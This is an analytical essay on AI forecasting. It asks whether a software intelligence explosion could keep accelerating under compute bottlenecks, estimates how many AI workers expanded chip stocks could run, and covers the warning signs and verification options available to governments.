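Each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find, so the software loop could slow down. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) worked out what it would take to keep the loop accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to keep learning to do more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans would limit the pace of progress. It would also have to become more efficient at the tasks it could already do, or the same chips would be spread more thinly across the growing number of tasks.

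Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns to research. The return is one if doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. If the return is above one, each round of progress makes the next come faster. Tadepalli estimated the return at 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and at 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. It did so in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

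Faster fabs would make a large difference if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself. Similar equations imply that if AI did all the research, chips grew at a continuous rate *g* and the return to efficiency *r* were below one, effective compute would eventually grow at *g* ÷ (1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, chip growth of 1.55-fold a year would make effective compute grow 2.4-fold a year. If an industrial explosion raised chip growth to 2.4-fold, effective compute would grow 5.8-fold.

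If the return is above one, most of the software gains could come before chip production speeds up. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. On the central timeline, chip production doesn't start growing quickly until nine years after AGI.

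In a 2026 paper, Davidson and co-authors analyze the whole economy instead of software alone. As Tadepalli describes it, AI is one sector among several, and advances in each sector spill over into the others. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a 1% gain in software leads to another 0.8% gain in software and 0.4% in hardware, while a 1% gain in hardware leads to another 0.5% in hardware and 0.4% in software. The gains in both sectors would shrink every round without the spillovers, but with them, a 1% gain in each sector leads to gains of 1.2% in software and 0.9% in hardware, then 1.32% and 0.93%, and the combined gain keeps growing.

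The paper also models automation task by task to study how much its speed matters. A delay in one machine is a different kind of bottleneck from slow automation. Until fabs sped up, hardware could contribute to the combined gains only through better chip designs and the ordinary growth of chip production.

### Whether research runs short of experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, which use compute. A million AI researchers could propose ideas much faster than a fixed number of chips could test them. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training.

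Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a standard economic formula:

speed of progress = (0.5*K*^ρ + 0.5*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

*K* is compute and *L* is research labour, both measured relative to today. The parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, progress has a maximum speed however much labour is available. The table shows the speed with compute held fixed.

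| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times as fast | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |

Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that at this value a shortage of compute would soon stop a software explosion. Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks ρ is more likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. Davidson also points out that manufacturing studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a software explosion would change it by several factors of ten.

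The speed-up at Anthropic can't settle the dispute yet. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if AI had doubled overall progress, software would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before, because growth in training compute supplies the rest. Cotra inferred that AI must have multiplied researchers' work about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12-fold. But in the table, ten times the labour gives speeds of 2.4 to 3.2 for all three values of ρ, and the predictions differ clearly only at around a hundred times the labour.

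Past spending by AI companies doesn't settle whether more research labour could make up for a shortage of compute either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. Labour appeared to substitute easily for compute when the paper measured raw compute, but hardly at all when it measured the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The paper had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

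Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing software progress. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. However, as Tillman and Davidson discuss in the Forethought podcast, some important methods, such as the transformer, show their advantage only at large scale. Small experiments could therefore miss them.

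In early 2025, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Research has become much more automated since then, but the uncertainty about experiments remains.

New chips would matter more if the bottleneck were stronger. In the formula, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the maximum speed a thousandfold. The gain would be smaller if companies used the new chips mainly for larger training runs, because near-frontier experiments would then need more compute too. Slow fab growth would therefore limit AI progress most if software research needed ever more experiments.

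### How many AI workers a thousandfold increase could run

The 31 million H100-equivalents in use in autumn 2026 could perform about 6.2 × 10²² operations a second at peak speed. A thousand times as many could perform 6.2 × 10²⁵. Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the larger stock of chips could match 62 billion brains if every chip ran AI workers at full speed.

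Real chips would do less, partly because companies use roughly half of AI chips to run models and the rest to train them, according to 80,000 Hours. If the chips running models averaged 30% of their peak speed, the total would fall to 9.3 billion AI workers. But AI workers can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job, so they could do the work of about 39 billion full-time employees.

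Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table applies the same assumptions to the whole range, with starting points in autumn 2026 and late 2029.

| Deployed compute | Workers if a brain needs 10¹⁷ | Workers if it needs 10¹⁵ | Workers if it needs 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | 390,000 | 39 million | 3.9 billion |
| Late 2029 | 6 million | 600 million | 60 billion |
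| 1,000 times autumn 2026 | 390 million | 39 billion | 3.9 trillion |
| 1,000 times late 2029 | 6 billion | 600 billion | 60 trillion |

Estimates of how much compute a brain needs are uncertain by a factor of 10,000, which is larger than the thousandfold increase itself. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right and AGI arrives at the start of 2030, AI workers would outnumber the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers after about four years of ordinary compute growth, before an industrial explosion could affect the fabs. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, matching the human workforce would require almost a 600-fold increase in compute, which would take about 12 years with an industrial explosion and 14 or 15 without one.

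Another estimate is similar to the middle column. According to 80,000 Hours, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had enough compute in 2025 to run about seven million AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5. If OpenAI had an eighth of the world's compute, the world could have run 56 million. But GPT-5 could not do most jobs, and a more capable model might need more compute per worker. In GATE, the number of AI workers reaches 500 billion after 15 years, close to the 600 billion in the bottom row.

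Better software would change these numbers too. If the compute needed per AI worker fell threefold a year, the same chips could run 27 times as many workers after three years. A software explosion could bring that gain within a year.

Companies might not want billions of AI workers if those workers could only do digital work. 80,000 Hours suggests that everyone might eventually have a hundred AI experts checking every small decision, and another chip would then earn less than it cost. Robots would let the extra AI workers do physical work too, so demand for the last few doublings of compute may depend on the same robots that would build the fabs.

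### Warning signs

Slow fab growth would give forecasters and governments time to see a hardware explosion coming. The Samsung engineer argued that new fabs and equipment orders would be visible years before they affected AI, which would leave time to test safety methods and adapt institutions. For example, ASML could not build the thousands of extra EUV machines needed without a large, visible expansion of its suppliers.

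The engineer suggested that people who work on AI safety could then focus less on chip production and more on algorithms. That is sensible for the next few years, but growth from existing fabs still matters because compute could rise about 50-fold in the nine years after AGI even without an industrial explosion.

A software explosion would give much less warning. It could happen inside existing data centres, and the Forethought podcast describes it as faster and harder to govern than an explosion that needs new chips and factories. AI companies hold most of the data that would reveal it, and Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for making that data public. Tadepalli's results suggest first measuring how quickly frontier models become more efficient, since knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress could sustain itself.

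Anthropic has described a future in which AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company also said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Counting EUV machines could help governments verify limits on new chip production, but they would need information from inside data centres to tell whether developers were still improving AI on existing chips.
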